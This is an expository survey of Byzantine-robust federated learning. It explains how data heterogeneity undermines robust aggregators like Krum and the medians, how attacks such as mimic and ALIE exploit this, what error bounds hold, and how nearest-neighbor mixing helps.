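# Bucketing, resampling and nearest-neighbor mixing before robust aggregation

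## Why differences between honest clients defeat robust aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, wearable devices or vehicles. Each client computes on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results to improve the model. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists mobile devices, recommendation systems and the fine-tuning of large language models among the uses of federated learning. The server never sees the data, so it has little to check a client's result against, and a single client that sends garbage can ruin the model. Robust aggregators combine the results in ways that limit this damage. They work well when the honest clients hold similar data, but often work badly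 when the data differ. Bucketing, resampling and nearest-neighbor mixing address this problem by averaging some of the clients' results together before the robust aggregator runs.

### A training round and its threat model

Training proceeds in rounds. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, write one out as follows. The server sends the current model parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ to all $n$ clients. Each honest client $i$ computes the gradient $g_t^{(i)}$ of its loss, a vector with one entry per parameter that gives the direction in which the model's error on that client's data rises fastest, and sends it back. The server combines the $n$ vectors into a single vector $R_t$ and steps the other way:

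$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma R_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Most practical systems change one detail. A client estimates its gradient from a small random batch of its data, and sends a running average of these estimates, the momentum $m_t^{(i)} = \beta m_{t-1}^{(i)} + (1-\beta) g_t^{(i)}$, in place of the latest one. "Update" will mean whichever of the two vectors the client sends.

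With no attackers, $R_t$ is the plain average. A single attacker can make this average equal any $v$ by sending $nv - s$, where $s$ is the sum of the other clients' updates.

The usual threat model assumes a powerful attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) treats a fixed set of $f$ of the $n$ clients as Byzantine, a term that goes back to Lamport, Shostak and Pease's "Byzantine generals" problem. These clients may send any vector, collude, and know the internal state of every other client. The server doesn't know which clients they are. The fraction $\delta = f/n$ has to stay below one half, since no method can give a guarantee once attackers make up half of the clients. The model also covers accidents, such as a software bug, a failing chip or a corrupted dataset, because the vectors a Byzantine client may send include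 any that a fault could produce.

The server must therefore aim for the average over the honest clients instead of all clients, without knowing which ones are honest.

### What heterogeneity measures

Two honest clients can send different updates for two reasons. The batches are random, so even clients with identical data will disagree a little; the literature writes the variance of this noise as $\sigma^2$. And the clients may simply hold different data. A phone whose owner writes in Finnish and a phone whose owner writes in Portuguese would pull a keyboard model in different directions even if both computed their gradients exactly. Heterogeneity is this second kind of disagreement, and the standard way to measure it is to bound the mean squared distance between the honest clients' exact gradients and their average:

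$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\left\|\nabla \mathcal L_i(\theta)-\nabla \mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\right\|^2\le \zeta^2 \quad\text{for all } \theta.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients, $\mathcal L_i$ is the loss of client $i$, and $\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}$ is the average loss over $\mathcal H$. Allouah and colleagues write $G^2$ for the same bound.

The distinction matters because the easy remedies, larger batches and momentum, reduce only the sampling noise $\sigma^2$. Momentum does this by averaging over roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ past gradients, or ten at the common setting $\beta = 0.9$. Neither remedy makes the Finnish phone's gradient more like the Portuguese phone's. Karimireddy and colleagues note that when the data differ by client, the drop in accuracy stays large however big the batches get.

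### The rules that replace the average

Four robust rules recur throughout the literature on pre-aggregation, and they serve as the base aggregators to which bucketing or mixing is added.

Krum returns the whole update of one client, the one whose neighbors lie closest to it. For each update $x_i$, let $N_i$ be the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it. Then

$$\mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=x_k,\qquad k=\arg\min_i\sum_{j\in N_i}\|x_i-x_j\|^2 .$$

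Some authors count slightly more neighbors. Allouah and colleagues, for example, use the nearest $n-f$ updates, including the update itself. With either count, the server must compare all pairs of updates, so the computation grows with $n^2$.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value over the clients for each entry of the vector. With an even number of clients, it averages the two middle values, which matters in small systems. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) has only four clients, so the median is the same as a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end.

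The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, $\arg\min_v \sum_i \|v-x_i\|$. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. It has no closed-form solution, so implementations approximate it by iteration. Many papers call it RFA, after "robust federated averaging".

The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. It discards the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n-2f$.

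A fifth rule, centered clipping, will turn up often as the main rival to pre-aggregation. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced it in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). The server starts from a guess $v$ of the average and lets every client pull the guess toward its own update, but by no more than a fixed radius $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{CClip}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right).$$

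If the radius is wide enough that no update gets clipped, the formula reduces to the plain average. This helps in interpreting the experiments below.

### When nobody is typical

Krum and the two medians rely on the honest updates forming one tight cluster whose center is close to their average. Wang and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that these rules typically assume identical data distributions and become suboptimal without them.

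Karimireddy and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong. There are $2n+1$ honest clients and no attackers. Client $i$ holds the number $(-1)^i$, so $n+1$ clients hold $-1$ and $n$ clients hold $+1$. The true mean is $-1/(2n+1)$, which is close to 0. The median and the geometric median are both $-1$, because $-1$ has a majority of one client. Krum always returns some client's value, and here it returns $-1$ because a client holding $-1$ has one more neighbor at distance zero than a client holding $+1$. All three rules therefore return $-1$, even though the clients' values almost cancel out.

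This example depends partly on the odd number of clients. With an even split, the median would average $-1$ and $+1$ and give the right answer, but a single attacker can break the tie. Allouah and colleagues use this construction, with half the honest clients at $-1$, half at $+1$, and the attackers at $+1$. Krum and both medians then return $+1$ as soon as there is one attacker, and the squared error equals the variance of the honest values.

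The plain average and the trimmed mean behave differently. Suppose 20 of 25 clients are honest and evenly split, and the other five are attackers at $+1$. The right answer is 0.

- The median, the geometric median and Krum return 1.
- The trimmed mean drops five values at each end, keeps ten at $+1$ and five at $-1$, and returns about 0.33.
- The plain average returns 0.2.

So every robust rule here does worse than no defense at all. Trimming makes matters worse than averaging because the values at the low end, which it throws away as suspicious, are all honest. The attackers didn't need to send anything strange. They only had to vote with one side. (Plain averaging of course remains defenseless against an attacker who sends a million instead of 1.)

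Real updates have millions of entries and rarely split into two neat groups, but honest clients with different kinds of data naturally form clusters. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes the same problem for the geometric median. When there are several honest clusters, the median returns a compromise point that may not match any client's descent direction, which slows training.

### Failure without any attacker

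Karimireddy and colleagues tested whether the toy example carries over to a neural network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. To make the data imbalanced, they thinned out the ten digit classes one after the other until the largest was 500 times the size of the smallest. To make it heterogeneous, they sorted the images by label and cut the sorted list into equal pieces, one per client. They then trained a small convolutional network for 4,500 rounds without momentum or attackers. (Their appendix lists 24 clients for this experiment, but their main text lists 20.) The scores are averages over the last 150 rounds of each of three runs.

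| Rule | Same distribution on every client | Imbalanced data, split by class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Centered clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

The drop from 98% to 80 or 90% greatly understates the damage, because the experimenters thinned the test images in the same way as the training images. A ratio of 500 over ten classes means that each class is about half the size of the one before, so the most common digit makes up about half of the test set, the top two about three quarters, and the top three about seven eighths. A model that has learned only the top three digits can thus score close to 88%, but it could hardly get past 30% on a test set with equal classes. Karimireddy and colleagues also conclude that models trained with the robust rules learned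 only the top two or three classes and ignored the rest.

The way the data is split among clients explains why. With 24 clients, about twelve hold only the most common digit, six hold the next one and three the third. The last three clients or so hold the seven rarest digits. A rule that favors what most clients agree on treats those three as outliers in every round.

This is probably the more worrying of the two failure experiments for anyone running such a system. The defense makes the model fail on most classes even when there is no attack, and accuracy on similarly skewed test data would barely drop.

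### Failure under an attacker who copies

Attackers can create an imbalance even when the honest clients' data is balanced. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed for this purpose, all Byzantine clients send exact copies of one honest client's update, which gives that client's data extra weight. A filter that uses only the updates cannot remove the copies without risking the removal of the original, because they are the same vector.

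The attackers can copy any honest client, but copying some does more harm than copying others. To choose one, they watch the honest updates for about one pass over the data, find the direction in which the updates vary most, and copy the client whose updates lie furthest out in that direction.

As an idealized case, suppose that five of 25 clients are attackers who all copy one honest client's update, and that all honest updates lie at the same squared distance $D$ from each other. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbors, so an ordinary honest client scores $18D$. The copied client has five neighbors at distance zero and scores only $13D$. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, which is the copied update or one of its copies, so the other 19 honest clients have no influence on that round.

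The experiment also had 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, but used a balanced MNIST. The 20 honest clients again received slices of the label-sorted data, so about two clients held examples of each digit. Training ran for 600 rounds without momentum.

| Rule under the mimic attack | Same distribution on every client | Split by class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
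| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centered clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |

The left-hand column is the control, and it makes the experiment convincing because the two columns differ only in how the data is distributed. The attack, the rules and the number of attackers are the same. When all clients have the same distribution, the attack has almost no effect, since copying one of many interchangeable clients adds no bias. When the data is split by class, Krum loses 53 percentage points. The order of the results also fits the toy example, with plain averaging ahead of Krum and both medians. Some of the differences are noisy, though, as scores varied between runs by about 7 points for Krum and 9 for the geometric median.

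Centered clipping is the exception in both tables, but this is limited evidence of its robustness. Its radius in these runs was 10, the value the researchers use when there is no momentum, and its scores are nearly those of the plain average, as would be expected if the clipping rarely took effect. Averaging does fairly well against copies of honest updates, so the mimic attack is a mild test for a rule that stays close to averaging.

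Wang and colleagues show that heterogeneity also causes bias in clipping. An attacker far from the guess $v$ still pulls it by $\tau/n$ in every step, so $f$ attackers who all pull in the same direction displace it by $\delta\tau$, even if the server started from the exact honest mean. The radius can't be very small, because it must leave room for differences between honest clients. With the radius from their theory, the displacement is $\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$ times the spread of the honest updates, so the bias grows with heterogeneity. When a fifth of the clients are attackers, it is 0.4 times the spread. In a two-dimensional demonstration with nine attackers among 19 clients, they started the iteration at the true mean, and it drifted to a biased point.

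### The other standard attacks

Four more attacks appear again and again in later experiments.

Under label flipping, a Byzantine client computes its update faithfully but on wrong labels, for instance with every digit $y$ replaced by $9-y$.

Sign flipping, which some papers call bit flipping, means sending the negative of the true gradient.

In the "A little is enough" (ALIE) attack, the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates in each coordinate. They then send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation, so that their vector stays among the honest updates.

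In inner-product manipulation, also known as "Fall of Empires", malicious clients send the honest mean multiplied by a factor, typically negative, to make the combined update point away from the true descent direction.

ALIE and inner-product manipulation both hide malicious vectors among the differences between honest clients, so heterogeneity makes both attacks stronger. If the honest standard deviation doubles, an ALIE attacker can shift its vector twice as far and remain just as inconspicuous. Karimireddy and colleagues found both attacks much stronger when the data differed by client.

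Allouah and colleagues ran all five attacks against the four base aggregators, with four Byzantine clients among 17 on MNIST. They dealt out the images by a Dirichlet distribution, a random way of dividing classes among clients in which a small parameter gives many clients mostly one class. The parameter was 0.1, their most extreme setting. For ALIE and inner-product manipulation they searched in every round for the strength that moved the aggregate furthest from the honest mean. The clients used momentum with $\beta = 0.9$. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.03%. The robust rules on their own got the following accuracies:

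| Rule | ALIE | Inner-product manipulation | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 10.28% | 12.76% | 51.17% | 86.78% |
| Geometric median | 92.01% | 65.61% | 93.94% | 57.86% | 96.85% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 68.74% | 19.48% | 33.34% | 27.96% | 64.01% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.16% | 69.96% | 36.87% | 27.45% | 89.83% |

Random guessing gets 10% accuracy on ten digits, so three of the five attacks reduced Krum to close to chance. These figures also overstate how well the rules would work in practice, because each is the highest test accuracy at any point in 800 rounds, and someone running a real system would need a clean test set to know when to stop.

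The most damaging attack depends on the rule. It is ALIE for Krum, inner-product manipulation for the coordinate-wise median, and sign flipping for the geometric median and the trimmed mean. The geometric median holds up well against ALIE, label flipping and mimic but loses 40 points to sign flipping, the crudest of the attacks, so testing it against only the first three would miss this weakness. This is a good reason to judge rules by their worst result across attacks, which is how Allouah and colleagues rank them.

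Mimic was very damaging in the earlier experiment but is the mildest attack here for three of the four rules. The two experiments differ in whether they use momentum, how they split the data, what share of clients are attackers and how they score the results, so it is hard to say which of these explains the gap. This table also has no control run with homogeneous data, so it doesn't show how much of the harm is due to heterogeneity and how much these attacks would do anyway.

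Karimireddy and colleagues recorded which client Krum selected in each round of a run with 20 clients, two of which flipped their labels. Krum chose one of the two attackers in almost every round. A likely reason is that each honest client held a narrow slice of the data, whereas the attackers had access to all of it. The attackers' updates would then resemble each other and lie nearer to the middle than any honest update did. If this explanation is right, Krum chose the attackers because it is designed to select the most central update.

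### Making the inputs more alike

An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with rare data, and the server cannot tell which from the update alone. This limits how much a better rule for choosing among the updates can help, and a lower bound on the error of any method makes the limit formal. However, the server can change the set of vectors it chooses from.

If the server randomly pairs the clients in the earlier example, which hold $+1$ or $-1$, and averages each pair, about half of the pairs contain one of each and average to 0. The rest divide about equally between $+1$ and $-1$. With more than a handful of clients, the median of these averages is almost certainly 0, which is very close to the true mean, whereas the median of the original values was off by a full unit. Pairing helps because it makes the median's inputs more alike, so a typical input better represents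 all of the clients. The drawback is that the server also averages in the attackers' vectors, and each one corrupts the contribution of any honest client it is paired with.

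## Deciding what guarantee to demand

Averaging does harm by mixing in the attackers' vectors. To judge whether it is still worthwhile, one has to know how much error the base aggregator makes on its own and how much error no method could avoid. Both amounts depend on how one measures error, and the literature on pre-aggregation has two definitions.

### Two definitions of a robust aggregator

Karimireddy and colleagues describe an "agnostic robust aggregator" by two numbers, $\delta_{\max}$ and $c$. Suppose that at least $(1-\delta)n$ of the $n$ updates are honest, with $\delta \le \delta_{\max} < 1/2$, and that the expected squared distance between any two honest updates is at most $\rho^2$. The output $\hat x$ must then satisfy

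$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat x-\bar x\|^2\le c\,\delta\,\rho^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the honest updates. "Agnostic" means that the rule may know $\delta$ but not $\rho^2$. This matters because the spread of the honest updates changes during training, and the server has no independent way to measure it. Centered clipping meets the error bound for up to 10% attackers, but its radius has to suit $\rho^2$, so it isn't agnostic.

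When $\delta = 0$, the bound holds only if the rule returns the exact average. Krum and both medians fail to do this in the earlier example, where clients hold $+1$ and $-1$ and none of them attacks.

Allouah and colleagues use a stricter definition. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 .$$

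The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the updates in $S$. The bound must hold for every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. The rule's output must therefore be close to the average of each such set, with a tighter bound when the updates in that set vary less.

If an oracle picked one honest client at random and the server used that client's update, the mean squared error would equal the variance, which corresponds to $\kappa = 1$. A guarantee of only $\kappa = 4$ is weaker than this baseline.

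Converting the second guarantee into the first is easy. The mean squared distance over all pairs of honest updates, counting each update's zero distance to itself, is exactly twice their variance. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ therefore has a squared error of at most $\kappa\rho^2/2$, and setting this equal to $c\delta\rho^2$ gives

$$c=\frac{\kappa n}{2f}.$$

So $c$ stays constant as the attackers get fewer only if $\kappa$ shrinks in proportion to $f/n$.

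The conversion doesn't work in the other direction, because the first definition bounds only an expectation over the random batches and any random choices the aggregator makes. A rule that is exactly right in 99 draws out of 100 and has an error 100 times the allowance in the remaining draw satisfies the first definition but not the second, which allows no such draw.

The two definitions also measure disagreement differently. Suppose 94 of 95 honest clients send the same vector, and the last, which has rare data, sends a vector at distance $D$ from it. Then $\rho^2 = D^2$, because $\rho^2$ is determined by the most distant pair, but the variance is only about $0.01D^2$. A bound derived through $\rho^2$ is therefore 48 times looser than one that uses the variance directly. Clients with rare data are to be expected in federated learning, so this difference matters in practice.

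When a rule has a bound on $\kappa$, that bound is the better guarantee to ask for, because it implies the other guarantee. For a step that shuffles the clients at random, such as bucketing, a bound in expectation is natural, and the remaining question is how much harm an unlucky shuffle can do.

### No rule gets below f/(n−2f)

Allouah and colleagues prove a lower bound on $\kappa$ with an example in which $n-f$ clients send 0 and the other $f$ send 1.

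Suppose first that the clients sending 1 are the attackers. The honest clients then all send 0, so their variance is zero and the definition requires the rule to return 0.

Now suppose that $f$ of the clients sending 0 are the attackers. The honest group consists of $n-2f$ zeros and $f$ ones. Its average is $f/(n-f)$ and its variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. The input is the same as before, so the rule still returns 0, and its squared error is $f^2/(n-f)^2$. Dividing the error by the variance gives

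$$\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

With 5 attackers among 100 clients, the limit is 0.056. The same construction shows why attackers must be a minority. If $n = 2f$, the honest group in the second case sends only ones, and the rule would have to return both 0 and 1.

Krum and the two medians stay far above this limit. When the number $m$ of honest clients is even, the split into $+1$ and $-1$ from the previous section, with the attackers joining the $+1$ side, makes these rules' squared error equal to the variance, so $\kappa \ge 1$. When $m$ is odd, one side has an extra honest client, and the ratio of squared error to variance is $(m-1)/(m+1)$. Allouah and colleagues summarize both cases as $\kappa \ge 1/3$. This bound is a little low, because the smallest odd $m$ that can occur is 3, which gives 1/2, and 95 honest clients give 0.98.

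This bound doesn't depend on the number of attackers, so these three rules don't get more accurate when there are fewer of them. With one attacker among 1,000 clients, Krum's coefficient is still near 1, while the general limit for that case is about 0.001.

### What the base aggregators can promise

Allouah and colleagues also prove bounds from the other side, and the arguments explain why the trimmed mean behaves differently from the rest.

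Take the geometric median $g$, and let $r$ be its distance from the honest average $\bar x$. Moving from $\bar x$ to $g$ can bring the point closer to each of the $f$ attackers by at most $r$. It takes the point away from each honest update $x_i$ by at least $r-2\|x_i-\bar x\|$. Since $g$ minimizes the total distance, the move cannot increase the total, and so

$$(n-2f)\,r\ \le\ 2\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x\| .$$

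Squaring both sides and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\kappa \le 4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$. The bound stays at 4 or above however small $f$ gets, because all the honest clients contribute to the sum on the right.

In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the same bound holds for each entry of the coordinate-wise median. Summing over the entries gives the same bound for the whole vector, regardless of the number of parameters. The earlier bound by Karimireddy and colleagues for the coordinate-wise median grows with the number of parameters, even after bucketing, and would be useless for a model with millions of them.

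The trimmed mean keeps $n-2f$ values, at most $f$ of them from attackers, and drops at most $2f$ of the $n-f$ honest values. The kept group and the honest group therefore differ in at most $3f$ values. The attackers' values that remain can't be extreme, because for each one a separate dropped honest value lies at least as far from the honest average. The number of terms that contribute to the error is thus proportional to $f$, and the bound shrinks as the attackers get fewer.

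The proof for Krum uses the fact that at least $n-2f$ of the chosen update's nearest neighbors are honest. It covers a variant of Krum that uses slightly more neighbors than the original.

A recent rule comes closer to the limit than any of these. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, analyze a form of centered clipping based on an estimator due to the statistician Peter Huber. In each iteration, the server sets the clipping radius to the $2f$-th largest distance between an update and its current guess. Each iteration multiplies the influence of the starting guess by $2f/(n-f)$, which is about a tenfold reduction with 5 attackers among 100 clients. As that influence vanishes, the coefficient approaches $\kappa = 2f/(n-3f)$, provided that fewer than a third of the clients are attackers. Gaucher and colleagues know of no rule with a smaller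 proven coefficient.

The last two columns below follow from the formulas. The last column uses the client and attacker counts from the MNIST experiment with five attacks.

| Rule | Proven bound on $\kappa$ | $n=100$, $f=5$ | $n=17$, $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | $\frac{6(n-f)}{n-2f}$ | 6.33 | 8.67 |
| Geometric median | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.46 | 8.35 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.46 | 8.35 |
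| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$ | 0.35 | 3.85 |
| Huber-type clipping | $\frac{2f}{n-3f}$ | 0.12 | 1.60 |
| Limit for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.056 | 0.44 |

(The tables of Gaucher and colleagues print larger expressions for Krum and the trimmed mean, with $6f/(n-2f)$ inside the brackets where the original proofs have $f/(n-2f)$. The values above follow the proofs.)

With 5 attackers among 100, Krum's bound is 114 times the limit and the medians' bound is 80 times the limit. Part of this gap may be slack in the proofs, but the lower bound of 0.98 shows that at least a factor of 17 is real, and this is the gap a pre-aggregation step has to close. With 4 attackers among 17, the limit rises to 0.44 and the lower bound for these three rules is 0.86, so only a factor of about two is certain. A pre-aggregation step can therefore improve worst-case guarantees most when attackers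 are rare.

The trimmed mean already has the right order. Under the first definition, its $c$ is 3.1 with one attacker among 100 clients and 3.5 with five, whereas Krum's falls from 303 to 63. In theory, a pre-aggregation step can improve the trimmed mean only by a constant factor.

But the coefficients don't predict which rule will do best in practice. In the MNIST experiment, the trimmed mean's worst result across the five attacks was far below the geometric median's, although the trimmed mean's bound is less than half as large. Allouah and colleagues found that mixing also improves the trimmed mean's accuracy considerably, and suspect that only an average-case analysis could explain this. A worst-case coefficient covers inputs that real attacks may never produce, and at this share of attackers all the proven values except the limit are above 1. Requiring a small $\kappa$ is sensible, but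 it can't replace testing against attacks.

### The limit on the trained model

The error discussed so far is that of a single round, but the operator wants a good final model. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a limit for that too. For any training algorithm, there are loss functions for the honest workers, with heterogeneity at most $\zeta^2$, on which the final model's expected squared gradient norm, which would be zero at a true optimum, is at least of order $\delta\zeta^2$.

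In this proof, the server again receives one set of inputs that has two explanations. The model has a single parameter $x$. A fraction $1-\delta$ of the clients have the loss $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2$, which is smallest at 0. The remaining $\delta n$ clients send gradients that fit the loss $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2-\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt\delta}x$, which pulls the model toward positive values.

In one case all clients are honest, but $\delta n$ of them have unusual data. The average loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2-\zeta\sqrt\delta\,x$, which is minimized at $\zeta\sqrt\delta/\mu$, and the heterogeneity is $(1-\delta)\zeta^2$, which the assumption allows. In the other case those $\delta n$ clients are attackers who made up their loss function, and the honest clients' average loss is minimized at 0.

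The server receives identical gradients in both cases, whatever values of $x$ it asks about, so it ends up with the same model. That model is at least half the distance between the two minima away from one of them. The gradient there is $\mu$ times the distance, so in one of the two cases

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\ \ge\ \left(\mu\cdot\frac{\zeta\sqrt\delta}{2\mu}\right)^2=\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}.$$

Longer training doesn't help, because the argument holds for any number of rounds. With 5% attackers the remaining gradient norm is at least $0.11\zeta$, and with 4 attackers among 17 clients it is at least $0.24\zeta$.

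The error can occur even in the first case, where nobody attacks, because a server that gets the second case exactly right must ignore the unusual clients altogether, including when they are honest people with rare data. Guarding against attackers therefore harms the clients who are least like the others, even if no attackers ever turn up.

This limit also implies that the $\kappa$ to aim for is of order $f/n$. Gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule stalls at a squared gradient norm of order $\kappa\zeta^2$, so a $\kappa$ of this order reaches the limit up to a constant factor, and a $\kappa$ of higher order leaves avoidable error.

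### When disagreement grows with the gradient

The limit assumes that one number $\zeta^2$ bounds the disagreement at every setting of the model. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails even for ordinary linear regression. For example, two honest clients might fit a line through the origin with slope $\theta$, each with a single data point. The first has input 1 and target 0, so its gradient is $\theta$. The second has input 0 and target 1, so the slope doesn't affect its prediction and its gradient is always 0. The mean squared distance from the average gradient is $\theta^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed bound once $\theta$ is large enough.

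They therefore let the permitted disagreement grow with the average gradient. In the definition of heterogeneity, the constant bound $\zeta^2$ gives way to

$$\zeta^2+B^2\,\|\nabla \mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\|^2 .$$

In the two-client example the average gradient is $\theta/2$, so the condition holds with $\zeta = 0$ and $B = 1$.

The new term lowers the breakdown point, the share of attackers at which no algorithm can guarantee anything. Under the old assumption it is one half. Under the new one it is

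$$\frac{f}{n}=\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

A simplified version of their construction shows where this comes from. Suppose that $n-2f$ honest clients have flat losses, so they always send a zero gradient. Only the other $f$ honest clients have data that bears on the parameter, and their losses are all minimized at 0. The $f$ attackers behave like clients whose losses are minimized at another point $z$. The server cannot tell which of these two groups of $f$ clients is honest, and the attackers can choose $z$ to be as far from 0 as they like.

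Only the bound on heterogeneity could rule this out. A share $p=f/(n-f)$ of the $n-f$ honest clients send a gradient $g$ and the rest send zero, so the honest gradients have mean $pg$ and variance $p(1-p)\|g\|^2$. With $\zeta=0$, the condition allows this if $(1-p)/p\le B^2$, or equivalently $f/n\ge 1/(2+B^2)$.

When data is heterogeneous, attackers can win on a given question by outnumbering only the honest clients whose data bears on it. If just 5 of 95 honest clients hold any examples of a rare class, then 5 attackers can match them despite making up only 5% of the system. This case corresponds to $B^2 = 18$ in the formula.

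Below the breakdown point, the squared gradient norm that an algorithm can guarantee is at best

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,\zeta^2 .$$

Gaucher and colleagues still used both results as the benchmark in 2026. For $B=0$ and 5 attackers among 100, the fraction in the middle is again 0.056. It rises to 0.125 at $B^2=10$ and to 1 at $B^2=17$, just before the breakdown. With 4 attackers among 17, the breakdown comes much sooner, at $B^2=2.25$.

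If $\zeta=0$, this lower bound disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues had already shown that training can then reach an exact optimum, as long as $B^2$ is small enough for the share of attackers. Having $\zeta=0$ requires every honest client's gradient to vanish at the same model, which can happen when the model is large enough to fit everyone's data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this typical of realistic settings, but it seems doubtful when clients' data conflict. For example, two phone owners may type the same words and continue them differently, when nothing in the model's input identifies the phone.

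$B$ is hard to determine for a real system. For convex losses, *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu-1$ always suffices, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any client's loss and $\mu$ is, roughly, the smallest curvature of the average loss. If $L_{\max}/\mu$ is 10, this gives a breakdown point below 5%. But this value of $B$ is pessimistic, and the breakdown theorem only shows that some problem with this $B$ is hopeless, not necessarily the one at hand. On a real regression dataset, nearest-neighbor mixing with the trimmed mean tolerated 3 attackers among 10 clients, although each honest client held only one data point.

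A second experiment in the same work found that training broke down well before attackers made up half of the clients. Ten honest clients each held MNIST digits of a single class and trained a logistic regression model, while one to nine attackers flipped the signs of their gradients. The server applied nearest-neighbor mixing and then one of the four base aggregators. All four combinations consistently failed to converge once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, which happened from the fourth attacker on. Allouah and colleagues see their theorem as the first formal justification of such failures. The result fits a $B^2$ of about 2, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem covers all possible algorithms and the experiment tested only one family of them against one attack. Those methods may break down earlier than they need to.

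A rule's coefficient $\kappa$ limits how much growing disagreement, measured by $B^2$, it can handle. The matching guarantee for gradient descent needs $\kappa B^2<1$. With 5 attackers among 100, the proven coefficients satisfy this for $B^2$ up to 0.16 with Krum, 0.22 with the medians, 2.8 with the trimmed mean and 8.5 with Huber-type clipping. A rule with the smallest possible $\kappa$ would reach 18, but Allouah and colleagues knew of no such rule in 2023. Nearest-neighbor mixing brings $\kappa$ down to the right order for all four base aggregators, but the remaining constant factor still reduces the tolerance for attackers somewhat.

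## Mixing each update with its nearest neighbors

Nearest-neighbor mixing, or NNM, makes the honest updates more alike without shuffling the clients at random. Allouah and colleagues designed it to lower the coefficient $\kappa$ of rules such as Krum and the medians to order $f/n$, which these rules cannot reach on their own. It does so, but the constants in the proof are so large that, for many realistic numbers of clients and attackers, the proven coefficient is worse with mixing than without it.

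### The procedure

The server starts with the updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an assumed number of attackers $f$. For each update $x_i$ it does the following:

1. It computes the distance from $x_i$ to every update, including $x_i$ itself.
2. It selects the set $M_i$ of the $n-f$ updates with the smallest distances.
3. It replaces $x_i$ with their average,

$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in M_i}x_j .$$

The base aggregator then receives $y_1,\dots,y_n$ in place of the original updates.

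A group of $n-f$ updates is the largest that can exclude every attacker. If all attackers send vectors far from the honest updates, the $n-f$ updates nearest to each honest update are exactly the honest ones, so mixing replaces it with the average of all honest updates.

The earlier example with 25 clients shows the effect of mixing when the attackers stay close to the honest clients. Ten honest clients hold $-1$, ten hold $+1$, and five attackers also send $+1$, so the right answer is the honest mean, 0. Each client's update is replaced by the average of the 20 updates nearest to it. For a client at $+1$, these are all 15 updates at $+1$ and five at $-1$, which average 0.5. For a client at $-1$, they are ten at each value, which average 0. The base aggregator then receives ten zeros and fifteen values of 0.5. Krum and both medians return 0.5 instead of 1, which reduces their squared error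 from 1 to 0.25. The trimmed mean returns 0.33 with or without mixing.

If the five attackers send a million instead, every honest client's mixed vector is exactly 0. Each attacker's mixed vector is still an average of 20 values, five of which are a million, so it is near 250,000. Mixing doesn't remove these vectors, so the server still needs to apply a robust rule afterwards.

Nearest-neighbor averaging (NNA), an older method for clients that train without a server, uses the same kind of average. In NNA, each honest client centers the average on its own update, which it can trust. Allouah and colleagues point out that a server has no update it can trust. It therefore has to center an average on each update and rely on the base aggregator to handle the $f$ averages centered on attackers' vectors.

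The share of the base aggregator's inputs that contain an attacker's vector is not very informative about NNM, though it is a natural way to measure the downside of random groups. Attackers can raise this share to 100% under NNM by placing their vectors in the middle of the honest updates, which can get them into every average. But an attacker's vector can push an honest update out of an honest client's average only if it is at least as close to that client's update as the one it replaces, and the proof depends on this restriction.

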